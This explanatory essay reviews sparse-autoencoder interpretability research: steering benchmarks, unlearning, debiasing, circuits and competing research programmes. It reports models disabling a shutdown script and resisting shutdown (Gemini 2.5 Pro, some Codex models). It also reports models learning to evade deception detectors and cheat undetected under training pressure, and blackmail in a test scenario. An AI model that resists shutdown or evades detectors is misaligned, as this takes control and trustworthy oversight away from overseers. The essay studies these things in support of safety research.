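After its experiments, the DeepMind team saw SAEs mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. On this view, probes are the right tool when researchers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, while SAE latents may help when they don't know what to look for.

The experiments strongly support the advice about probes. Probes take little compute and did at least as well as SAEs on nearly every labelled task. The main exception is when the labels are bad, as in the grammar dataset.

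The evidence that latents help researchers discover unknown problems is weaker. OpenAI already knew about emergent misalignment when it looked for the toxic persona, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had openly remarked that it was being tested. The teams in the auditing game did not know the answer, but semantic search also worked well there. SAEs did reveal unexpected faults in several datasets, and researchers showed only afterwards that simpler methods could have found them. In the clearest example, human-written texts tended to end with a space and AI-written ones with a full stop. Researchers could also have found this, without suspecting punctuation beforehand, by running an ordinary classifier over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

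The advantage of latents in these cases was mostly convenience. A classifier gives researchers one direction to interpret, while an SAE gives them a list of separate latents to investigate, often already labelled. This can save a lot of time once someone has trained the SAE. No study here shows SAEs finding a dangerous behaviour that other methods had looked for and missed.

Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He thinks it matters more when researchers know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might be telling people what they already believe instead of what it represents as true. Both strategies produce the same answer whenever people's beliefs are correct, so researchers need questions that people get wrong to tell them apart. On the hardest questions, researchers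 may not know when people are wrong. Someone who could read the model's latents might still be able to tell which strategy it was using.

Another researcher doubted that this would often happen in practice, because anyone willing to put great effort into interpretability could put it into better data instead. Marks's main practical example, removing the influence of gender from a classifier of people's professions, also turned out to be easier than it had seemed, because deleting gendered words worked well.

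### Predicting capabilities and comparing training methods

Sharkey argues for capability prediction partly because behavioural tests can miss what a model is able to do. A model that fails every test of hacking ability might still succeed with a better prompt. If evaluators could see that the model had all the representations it needed for hacking, they could warn developers before anyone found that prompt.

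No published study appears to have shown this. In a convincing demonstration, researchers would predict from a model's internals that it had an ability, and only then find a prompt or a small amount of training that brought it out. They would also need to predict correctly that other models lacked the ability. The early rise of the toxic persona latent is a different kind of result, because it concerns a model's tendencies rather than its abilities, and the misaligned answers came from other models trained on more bad data.

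A list of latents also does not show that a model has an ability. One latent in Claude Mythos Preview is labelled "rootkit/backdoor", which refers to ways of keeping secret access to a computer. A model could use such a latent to recognise malicious code without being able to write any. To establish that the model can write such code, researchers would need to know how it combines this latent with others, which decompiling the network was supposed to show.

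Researchers have made a little more progress on comparing alignment methods. When Anthropic compared early and final versions of Sonnet 4.5, it also found that latents for harmful AI personas and for jailbreaks about misaligned AI systems were less active in the final version. Anthropic took this as a sign that training had genuinely improved the model's alignment. But it compared two stages of one training process. To choose between two alignment methods, a developer would have to apply both to the same starting model, compare the internal changes, and check that the model with the better internals also behaved better in situations the tests had not covered.

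### Decompiled models for auditors

Sharkey wanted developers to publish a decompiled version of each large model. He argued that society will depend on these models, so it is reasonable for their developers to bear part of the cost of making them understandable. Developers also have the computing power and software to do it. Auditors could then run the same tests for dangerous knowledge, bias or signs of dangerous abilities on every model, and regulators could eventually require certain internal properties. He thought this might let AI regulation move from managing risks to checking compliance with definite rules.

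Nobody can yet produce such a version of a large model. Relying on a poor substitute would also be risky, because the auditor would examine the decompiled network while the public used the original, and the two can give different answers. A regulator would have to set a minimum level of agreement between them and check it on the unusual inputs where unsafe behaviour is most likely.

Rules about internal properties would also face the problem that a model might pass a test with one dictionary and fail it with another, because SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. A developer that trained its own dictionary could, even unintentionally, choose one that made the model look safer. Regulators could reduce this risk by specifying the training procedure, requiring several runs, or letting auditors train dictionaries themselves, which would require giving them access to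 the original model's activations.

Anthropic has recommended that developers audit a model's internals as a standard part of safety testing before release. This would be easier to adopt than Sharkey's proposal, because developers can do the audits themselves with whatever tools they have. But outsiders would have to rely on the developer's account. Only Anthropic can repeat its experiments on Claude, for example, whereas anyone can run Google DeepMind's published SAEs on the open Gemma models and check what a latent does.

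## Changing a model's behaviour and training on internal evidence

An auditor who finds a worrying latent will usually want to change the model. Sharkey hoped that understanding a model's internals would give developers better ways to steer it, remove specific knowledge from it, or limit it to a chosen set of capabilities. He also considered using internal evidence in training. Researchers have tested steering the most, since it requires little more than a trained SAE and a label.

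### Adding a latent's direction

To steer with a latent, researchers add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations as the model runs:

*x*_steered = *x* + α*m* *v*

Here *v* is the direction, with length 1, *m* is the latent's maximum strength on ordinary text, and α is the steering factor. If *v* is (0.8, 0.6), *m* is 10 and α is 0.5, the model's activation changes by (4, 3). Researchers can instead clamp the latent at a fixed strength *c*. If its current strength is *z*, this adds (*c* − *z*)*v* to the activation.

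Either way, the model receives everything in the direction. Suppose the first number in the example represents baseball and the second represents gambling. A researcher who wants more baseball also gets three units of gambling for every four of baseball, whatever the value of α. Absorption can create such mixtures. The latent for "short" includes "starts with S", so steering with it should also favour other words that start with S.

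A latent can also detect something in the input without promoting it, which would mean making the model more likely to output it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". Steering with it had no useful effect at small and medium strengths, and at a large strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a layer 22 latent that promotes "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Latents in early layers mostly detected patterns in the input, those in late layers mostly promoted words, and few did both. Researchers who choose a latent for steering based only on the texts that activate it can therefore choose the wrong one.

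### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways to make a model bring up a concept. It used two layers each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of SAE latents. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions, five used to choose the steering factor and five to test it.

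A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Average score | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|
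| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Difference in means simply subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and steers with the result. Like the trained methods, it had labelled examples, which the SAE did not. But labelled examples didn't improve the SAE's steering when Wu and colleagues used them to choose a better latent for each concept. The average AUC for detecting concepts rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered badly.

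With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the automatic labels, which often described single words and missed more abstract concepts.

### Better choices of latent

Arad and colleagues improved the result by testing what each latent does to the output. They turned it up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the words it was supposed to promote became more likely. Discarding the latents with little effect raised the steering score for the 9-billion-parameter model:

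| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Much of the reported two- to threefold improvement was present before any filtering. The filter raised the scores by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. The filtered scores also cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while LoRA's scores cover all 500.

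In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels instead. They matched latents to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also scored higher with these labels, perhaps because they were easier to understand, and still beat the SAEs. Keeping only the best matches is also less suitable when a researcher needs a latent for a particular concept than when any good latent will do.

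Splitting causes further trouble because there may be no single latent that covers the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and that latents whose directions are close to a probe's tend to steer about equally well. It suggests adding these neighbours to the selection.

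For everyday control of a chatbot, prompting is simpler and works better than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research. Steering can make changes that would be hard to request in words. For instance, Anthropic used it to inhibit Claude's recognition of tests. Telling Claude in the prompt that the scenario was real might have made it more likely to treat the scenario as a test.

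### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR, 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well automatic labels predicted which texts would activate its latents, and used AxBench's method to score how well it steered the model.

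They then compared every pair of SAEs to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. The two rankings agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs, which gives a Kendall's rank coefficient of 0.298 (1 means the rankings agree on every pair, 0 that they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 that they always disagree). The link was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear link among those with hundreds of active latents.

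The researchers then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was about its next word. This improved steering by an average of 52.5 per cent over Arad and colleagues' filter. Among the selected latents, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

This is good evidence that a high interpretability score is a poor guide to which SAE will steer well. Understanding a latent could still help with steering, because the score only tests labels for what activates the latent. Labels for its effects, which deep description would include, might predict steering much better.

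### Removing knowledge and permitting capabilities

Steering can also weaken a concept. Sharkey suggested removing private information or dangerous knowledge this way, but the results have been discouraging. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. Setting latents to zero did not work, so they pushed them below zero. Doing this to a single latent removed the answers to some questions, with few side effects outside biology. When they used many latents to remove more, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. In an exchange that Marks reposted, a member of the Google DeepMind team listed unlearning among the SAE applications that had failed.

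The known faults of SAEs would make this difficult. If the knowledge is split among several latents, removing one leaves the knowledge in the others, and the reconstruction error may contain some too. Changing activations also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention. Editing pieces of the weights, as in the emoticon experiment, avoids that problem, but nobody has shown that it can remove a dangerous capability from a large model.

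Permitting only chosen capabilities would be even harder. When removing one concept, a developer can add the reconstruction error back to preserve everything else. But if only listed latents are permitted, the developer has to leave the error out, because it could contain something forbidden. Gao and colleagues found that leaving it out badly weakened GPT-4, even with every latent allowed.

### Removing a misleading cue

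A classifier can learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT to correct this without collecting better data. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could do perfectly by learning gender alone. SHIFT works as follows:

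1. Find the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person look at each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

The researchers tested the classifier on balanced data, where gender does not predict profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50 per cent is ideal. The last column shows its accuracy on the group it classified worst, such as male nurses.

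| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data. This looked like one of the best practical uses of SAEs until a follow-up, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, trained an ordinary classifier on the biased biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mr" deleted. At layer 1, the classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, and 89.2 per cent on its worst group. At layer 4, which the original experiment had used, accuracy was only 86.5 per cent.

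The follow-up also found that SHIFT depended mostly on individual words. Ten of the 55 latents that the original researchers removed came from the embedding, where the model has only just turned tokens into vectors. Removing those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, while removing only the other 45 gave 58.5 per cent.

To delete the words that carry a misleading cue, someone has to know about the cue and which words those are. SHIFT can reveal a cue that nobody had noticed, and might remove one that isn't tied to particular words, such as a preference for answers that flatter the reader. Marks still thinks the argument for SHIFT is sound, but is less confident that the method will work on harder tasks. The follow-up recommends trying SHIFT on a deception probe, or on the reward models that score answers during training.

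Researchers have made only limited progress towards such tests. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the biographies and compares its method with SHIFT. *SAEBench* includes an automated test based on SHIFT, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using it. When the test removed 500 latents, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. When it removed ten, two of the four SAEs still scored worse with more training. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether SHIFT would work with a good SAE and a careful person choosing the latents.

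### Penalising what a detector finds

SHIFT changes a classifier after training. Developers could instead use internal evidence to train the model itself, by minimising

task loss + γ × detector's score,

where the detector might be a latent or a probe for deception, and γ sets the size of the penalty. The model can reduce the penalty by giving up deception, or by representing it in a way the detector doesn't recognise. Either change makes the detector go quiet. Sharkey called an interpretability method "robust to training" if it would keep working under this pressure. He left open whether any method would, and wanted experiments to settle the question before anyone relied on such training for highly capable models that might be deceptive.

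The case for training on internal evidence is strongest when people can't judge a model's answers. Graders who can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one will reward both. A detector that can tell them apart could supply the missing information for millions of answers with little compute.

The case against training on a detector's output is that developers also need the detector to check the result. Suppose 100 training runs produce 20 deceptive models, and the detector flags 18 of them and no honest ones. Discarding the flagged models leaves 82, of which two are deceptive, so the rate falls from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. But the detector flags none of the remaining models, so it can't help find the last two. Training against the detector applies much more pressure than discarding finished models, because every update favours a lower score, whatever the reason for it.

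### Results on both sides

Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models on examples labelled with the help of a lie detector that reads a model's activations. In some settings, the model learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85 per cent of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

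Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in coding tasks where models tend to cheat. A large enough penalty and a strong limit on how far the model changed could together produce honest behaviour, but under other settings the model kept cheating undetected. Its internal representations also drifted during training even when there was no penalty. Developers who never train against a detector therefore still have to check that it works on the finished model.

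Two other results are more encouraging. Prasad and colleagues (2026), at Goodfire, used probes that detect invented facts to reward a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model during training. The trained model was 58 per cent less likely to make facts up, though this figure depends on still using the probes after training. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data that normally causes emergent misalignment, and removed directions for unwanted concepts, some found with SAEs, during the fine-tuning instead of adding a penalty. This made misaligned answers about ten times rarer. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes this method as one of the promising successors to SHIFT, but calls the settings fairly artificial.

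Together, these experiments show that training on internal evidence can work, but that it can also fail without the detector showing it. The researchers could tell which had happened because they had chosen behaviours they could check independently, such as stating invented facts, which can be looked up. A developer worried about a model that deceives people in ways they can't check could not tell. Most of the detectors were probes for one known behaviour, so the results provide little evidence about training against a whole dictionary of latents.

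Developers can reduce the risk by running the detector on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's answers. Training can't alter the copy's representations, but the new model might still learn to write answers that mislead the detector. Developers can also keep some detectors out of training and use them only for the final check. This protection weakens if developers keep adjusting the training until those detectors stop flagging the model, because they are then selecting by hand for a model the detectors don't flag.

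## How the agenda relates to other interpretability programmes

Sharkey planned to map the whole network first. He contrasted this with research that starts from one behaviour and looks for the parts of the network responsible for it. His main example was a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names.

### A circuit for one kind of sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule that gives the right answer is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The paper investigated whether the model's attention heads do something similar.

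They worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head sent along one route with what it sent when the sentence contained three unrelated names. If this reduced the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John", the route mattered. The gap was normally 3.56 on average. Three classes of head did most of the work:

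1. **Duplicate token heads** detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared, and pass on its earlier position.
2. **S-inhibition heads** carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from attending to "John" (the S stands for "subject").
3. **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class pushes against the right answer, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. Another, the backup name movers, takes over when the ordinary name movers are removed. Removing all the ordinary name movers therefore reduced the gap by only 5 per cent. Ablation can thus make an important part look unnecessary.

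When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the gap. But a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still leave out much of the mechanism. If a model contains two copies of a circuit and needs only one, an explanation that includes just one copy would pass this test. Removing that copy from both the explanation and the model would expose the omission, because the model would still work using the other copy but the explanation would fail.

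The researchers therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the model, and compared the two. The results were similar when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but they found differences as large as 3.09, almost the size of the original gap, when they searched for the worst sets. The explanation also leaves out the MLPs, although the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

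The circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should make it more likely to choose the wrong one. When they added "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding another mention of John instead did not have this effect. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

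### Who chooses the task and the parts

Sharkey called the study a very solid contribution but thought it approached the network from a human perspective. People had chosen the task, which the network might not treat as a separate task, and had chosen attention heads at particular positions as the network's parts. With another task and dataset, they might have reached different conclusions about what the same heads do.

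The study gives some support to this last point. Researchers had first described induction heads as a way to continue repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". In the name task, the same kind of head helps signal that a name is a repeat. Someone who knew only the original description would have misjudged the head's function here. Researchers using parameter decomposition later found that a single mechanism for attending to recent words was spread over several heads, which is another reason to doubt that heads are the right parts.

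Sharkey wanted interpretability to work more like genetics or proteomics, where researchers collect large datasets first and then form hypotheses from the patterns in them. Neural networks suit this approach because researchers can record activations and gradients far more easily than biologists can measure a cell. He still wanted researchers to test hypotheses, but he thought they would struggle to do this without a map of the network's parts.

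However, making the map also requires human choices. Anyone who trains an SAE chooses the text, the layer and the size of the dictionary, and assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. These assumptions can produce a "blue square" latent even when the model computes colour and shape separately. Jenner's question about what may count as a part applies here too.

Sharkey's approach therefore moves some human judgement from choosing the task to training the dictionary, where it is harder to notice. A reader of the name study can see at once that it covers only one kind of sentence and only attention heads. The map's advantage is that researchers make the training choices once for many behaviours, including ones they had not thought to study.

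Researchers also combine the approaches. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study the same task in GPT-2 small, focusing on the prompts the model gets wrong. The model was right 79.7 per cent of the time in that study, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the correct name outscored the other one 99.3 per cent of the time. Differences in the prompts or the scoring presumably explain the gap, which shows how much results on even a simple task depend on the setup.

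### Google DeepMind's case for pragmatism

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choosing a proxy task, which is a measurable task on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task might be to suppress a current model's recognition that it is being tested. The paper also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and using complicated ones only if those fail.

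The team's best argument is that researchers can fool themselves about progress without practical tests. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and lowered their reconstruction error, but could not say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. It learned more from practical tests, including its comparison of probes for harmful requests. Similarly, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests most effectively with a direction from a single pair of prompts, despite all the effort the field had put into SAEs.

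One of the team's own investigations shows how much a simple method, reading a model's written reasoning, can reveal. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it received a warning that it would shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. From its reasoning, the team found that the model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

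Google DeepMind also reports that another group, Palisade, found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The explanation for Gemini may be right, but the clearer prompt does not fix the problem in every model.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the company's weight-sparse models, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared behavioural experiments to adding print statements to a faulty program, each of which reveals one small fact, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can expose several mistaken assumptions at once. Understanding the mechanism matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is waiting for a chance to deceive.

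His other main argument is that future systems will probably differ from current ones, so a safety method that passes today's tests may later stop working. Developers who know why the method works can better judge when that will happen and are less likely to find out too late.

Gao also rejected the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can test explanations of features by replacing real activations with predicted ones, much as in Greenblatt's bet, and can test circuits in a similar way. He admitted that every existing method scores zero on the strongest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. Google DeepMind thinks researchers should also validate ambitious work on practical tasks.

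Gao cited his team's circuits as evidence of progress. They explain behaviours roughly as complex as the name task using about six neurons and attention channels, whereas the 26 heads in the name circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. The comparison favours the newer work because his team trained its models to be easy to read, as he acknowledged. Some circuits in a later replication also did not match what the unpruned model was doing.

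### Can anyone hold a full explanation?

The first commenter on Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is possible. AI systems learn more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the detail relevant to one question would not solve the problem, because something elsewhere in the network might invalidate the answer, and ruling that out would still require a person to account for the whole network.

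The commenter considered the weaker goal of giving a good but imperfect argument that nothing important is missing. Backup heads and heads that push against the right answer make even this hard. The commenter also wondered why anyone would call this goal ambitious rather than pragmatic. The objection is strong if one person has to understand the whole explanation, but weaker if AI systems write the explanation and a computer checks it. People would then have to trust the checker.

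### Control without understanding

Pragmatic research has the opposite weakness, because researchers can succeed at a proxy task by controlling a model without understanding it. Google DeepMind concedes that Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 used the model's internals mainly for control. If a direction meant to suppress the model's recognition of tests also contained something related to misbehaviour, steering with it would make the model behave worse even if the model had never been hiding anything. The team doubts that this happened, but a higher rate of misbehaviour alone could not rule it out.

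Researchers can choose proxy tasks that do require understanding, such as finding a hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Even these tasks can have shortcuts, such as searching the training documents in the auditing game. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 work, therefore explores freely and uses objective tasks mostly as a final check. Several directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail in the test scenario, so a team that aimed only to stop the remarks could have finished too early.

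A critic of the pragmatic approach argued that asking for practical results within ten years steers people away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be useful. A defender replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

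The pragmatic side has better evidence so far, because its methods have helped with problems in frontier models. But that evidence does not address Gao's concern about future models that behave well in every test people can devise.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Several other programmes try to define what makes an explanation correct. In causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, researchers write down a simple algorithm and test whether the network carries it out.

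Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third. The researchers identify the activations that they think store the first sum. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace those activations with the ones from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the activations do store the first sum, the network should add 9 and 3 and output 12. That output would be persuasive because neither input would normally give 12. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and measure how often the prediction is correct.

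This is a much stricter test than checking a latent's label against the texts that activate it. But someone has to propose the algorithm, and a flexible enough search can find activations that make a wrong algorithm pass. SAE latents or parameter subcomponents could narrow the search by providing candidate locations for each variable.

Causal scrubbing, which Gao wants to use on circuits, relies on a similar idea. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implies the change should not matter. If the model performs worse, the explanation has missed something.

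### Estimates and proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies heuristic arguments, which estimate a network's behaviour from its structure without the certainty of a proof. The initial estimate assumes that events are independent, and it is revised when a reason is found why they are not.

Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal conditions hold together, each of which holds on one input in 1,000. If nothing connects them, the estimated failure rate is one in a million, and testing 10,000 random inputs would have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching a failure. If researchers find that both conditions depend on the same feature, so that the second holds half the time when the first does, the estimate rises to one in 2,000. Sharkey thought ARC's work could be seen as an attempt to formalise descriptions of what a network's parts mean, which his own plan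 left informal.

Compact proofs offer certainty instead, and fit the suggestion made under Sharkey's post that an explanation should be a formal proof. Suppose a small network picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A proof could run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million. If researchers show that the network compares numbers in pairs and bound the effect of everything else, they might need to check only 64² = 4,096 cases. The shorter proof must make worst-case assumptions about whatever they have not explained, so it may guarantee a lower accuracy than the network achieves.

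This makes Sharkey's trade-off between length and accuracy precise. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried it on small transformers that perform this task. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. Small unexplained errors added up and were a major obstacle, as they are when transcoders replace every MLP in a model. Such proofs are far from covering a large language model.

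### Studying how a model learns

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's structure forms during training. It draws on singular learning theory, which relates what a network has learned to the shape of the loss around its current weights. A central measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. If *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

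*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ.

Suppose a network has two weights. If the loss is *w*₁² and the second weight has no effect, the allowed range of *w*₁ shrinks in proportion to ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the allowed region is a circle whose area shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ is 1. λ is higher in the second case because both weights must be precise, rather than just *w*₁, which makes the network more complex by this measure.

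According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have used λ to detect stages in training and to compare models that have the same training loss. A sudden change in λ can show when something new has formed, but not what it does. Applying SAEs or circuit analysis to checkpoints from before and after the change could help researchers find out. A dictionary trained on the finished model, in turn, does not show when or why its latents became useful.

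### Asking for an explanation in words

Other researchers train a language model, often a copy of the target model, to describe the target's activations directly. They insert an activation into this explainer and train it to answer questions such as what the text is about or what the target will do next. An auditor can then ask a question without reading a list of latents.

A natural language autoencoder uses text in place of an SAE's latents. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The method does not assume that features are separate directions, and nobody has to label the results afterwards.

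The text can still be misleading. It might include plausible but false details, or use words in ways that help the second model but confuse a person. An SAE latent at least has a fixed direction that researchers can ablate, whereas to test a description they first have to work out what to change inside the model.

Researchers can also train the target model to explain itself. Barez and colleagues warn that such a model may invent reasons, give different answers when the question changes slightly, or deliberately mislead. They recommend checking its claims by intervening on its internals and comparing them with other evidence, such as SAE latents. They think self-reports can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish that a model has no hidden goal. A "deception" latent that stays inactive cannot establish this either.

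### Where the programmes compete

| Programme | Unit | Standard of success | Route to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based circuits | Attention heads and other built-in parts | The circuit behaves like the model, even under ablation | Explain a known behaviour |
| Sparsity agenda | Latents, neurons or pieces of the weights | A short, accurate account of the whole network | Find problems nobody thought to test for |
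| Pragmatic research | Whatever works | Success on a proxy task | Detect or fix a particular problem |
| Causal abstraction | Variables in a proposed algorithm | Swapped activations give the predicted outputs | Check a claim about how a model decides |
| Heuristic arguments and compact proofs | Steps in an argument | An accurate estimate or a tight guarantee | Estimate or rule out failures that tests miss |
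| Developmental interpretability | Stages of training | Measurements that match when structures form | Understand how unsafe behaviour arises |
| Descriptions of activations | Statements in words | True answers or accurate reconstructions | Let auditors question a model's internals |

Sparse dictionaries compete most directly with other methods when researchers already know what they want to detect or change. In these cases, dictionaries have usually not outperformed probes or prompts. Developers also have alternatives that need no interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of the training data. The models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, a result that is hard to match by removing knowledge after training.

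The survey rates ambitious research high for robustness to deception and low for scalability. It rates pragmatic research medium for robustness and high for scalability. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements, not measurements. The high rating for robustness fits a complete explanation of a model better than the partial ones researchers have, because deception could be hidden in the part that nobody has explained.

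Causal abstraction and compact proofs both require candidate parts, which sparse methods can supply. The sparsity agenda, in turn, needs a stricter definition of a correct explanation, which those programmes are trying to provide. PISCES, a method for removing a concept from a model, combines SAE latents with weight editing. It uses the latents to identify the concept, then edits the MLP output weights that write them. According to Barez and colleagues, this reduced accuracy on the targeted concepts to near chance while preserving general abilities, and was more selective than earlier methods. The edit requires the dictionary to have latents for the concept, but does not require a complete map of the model.
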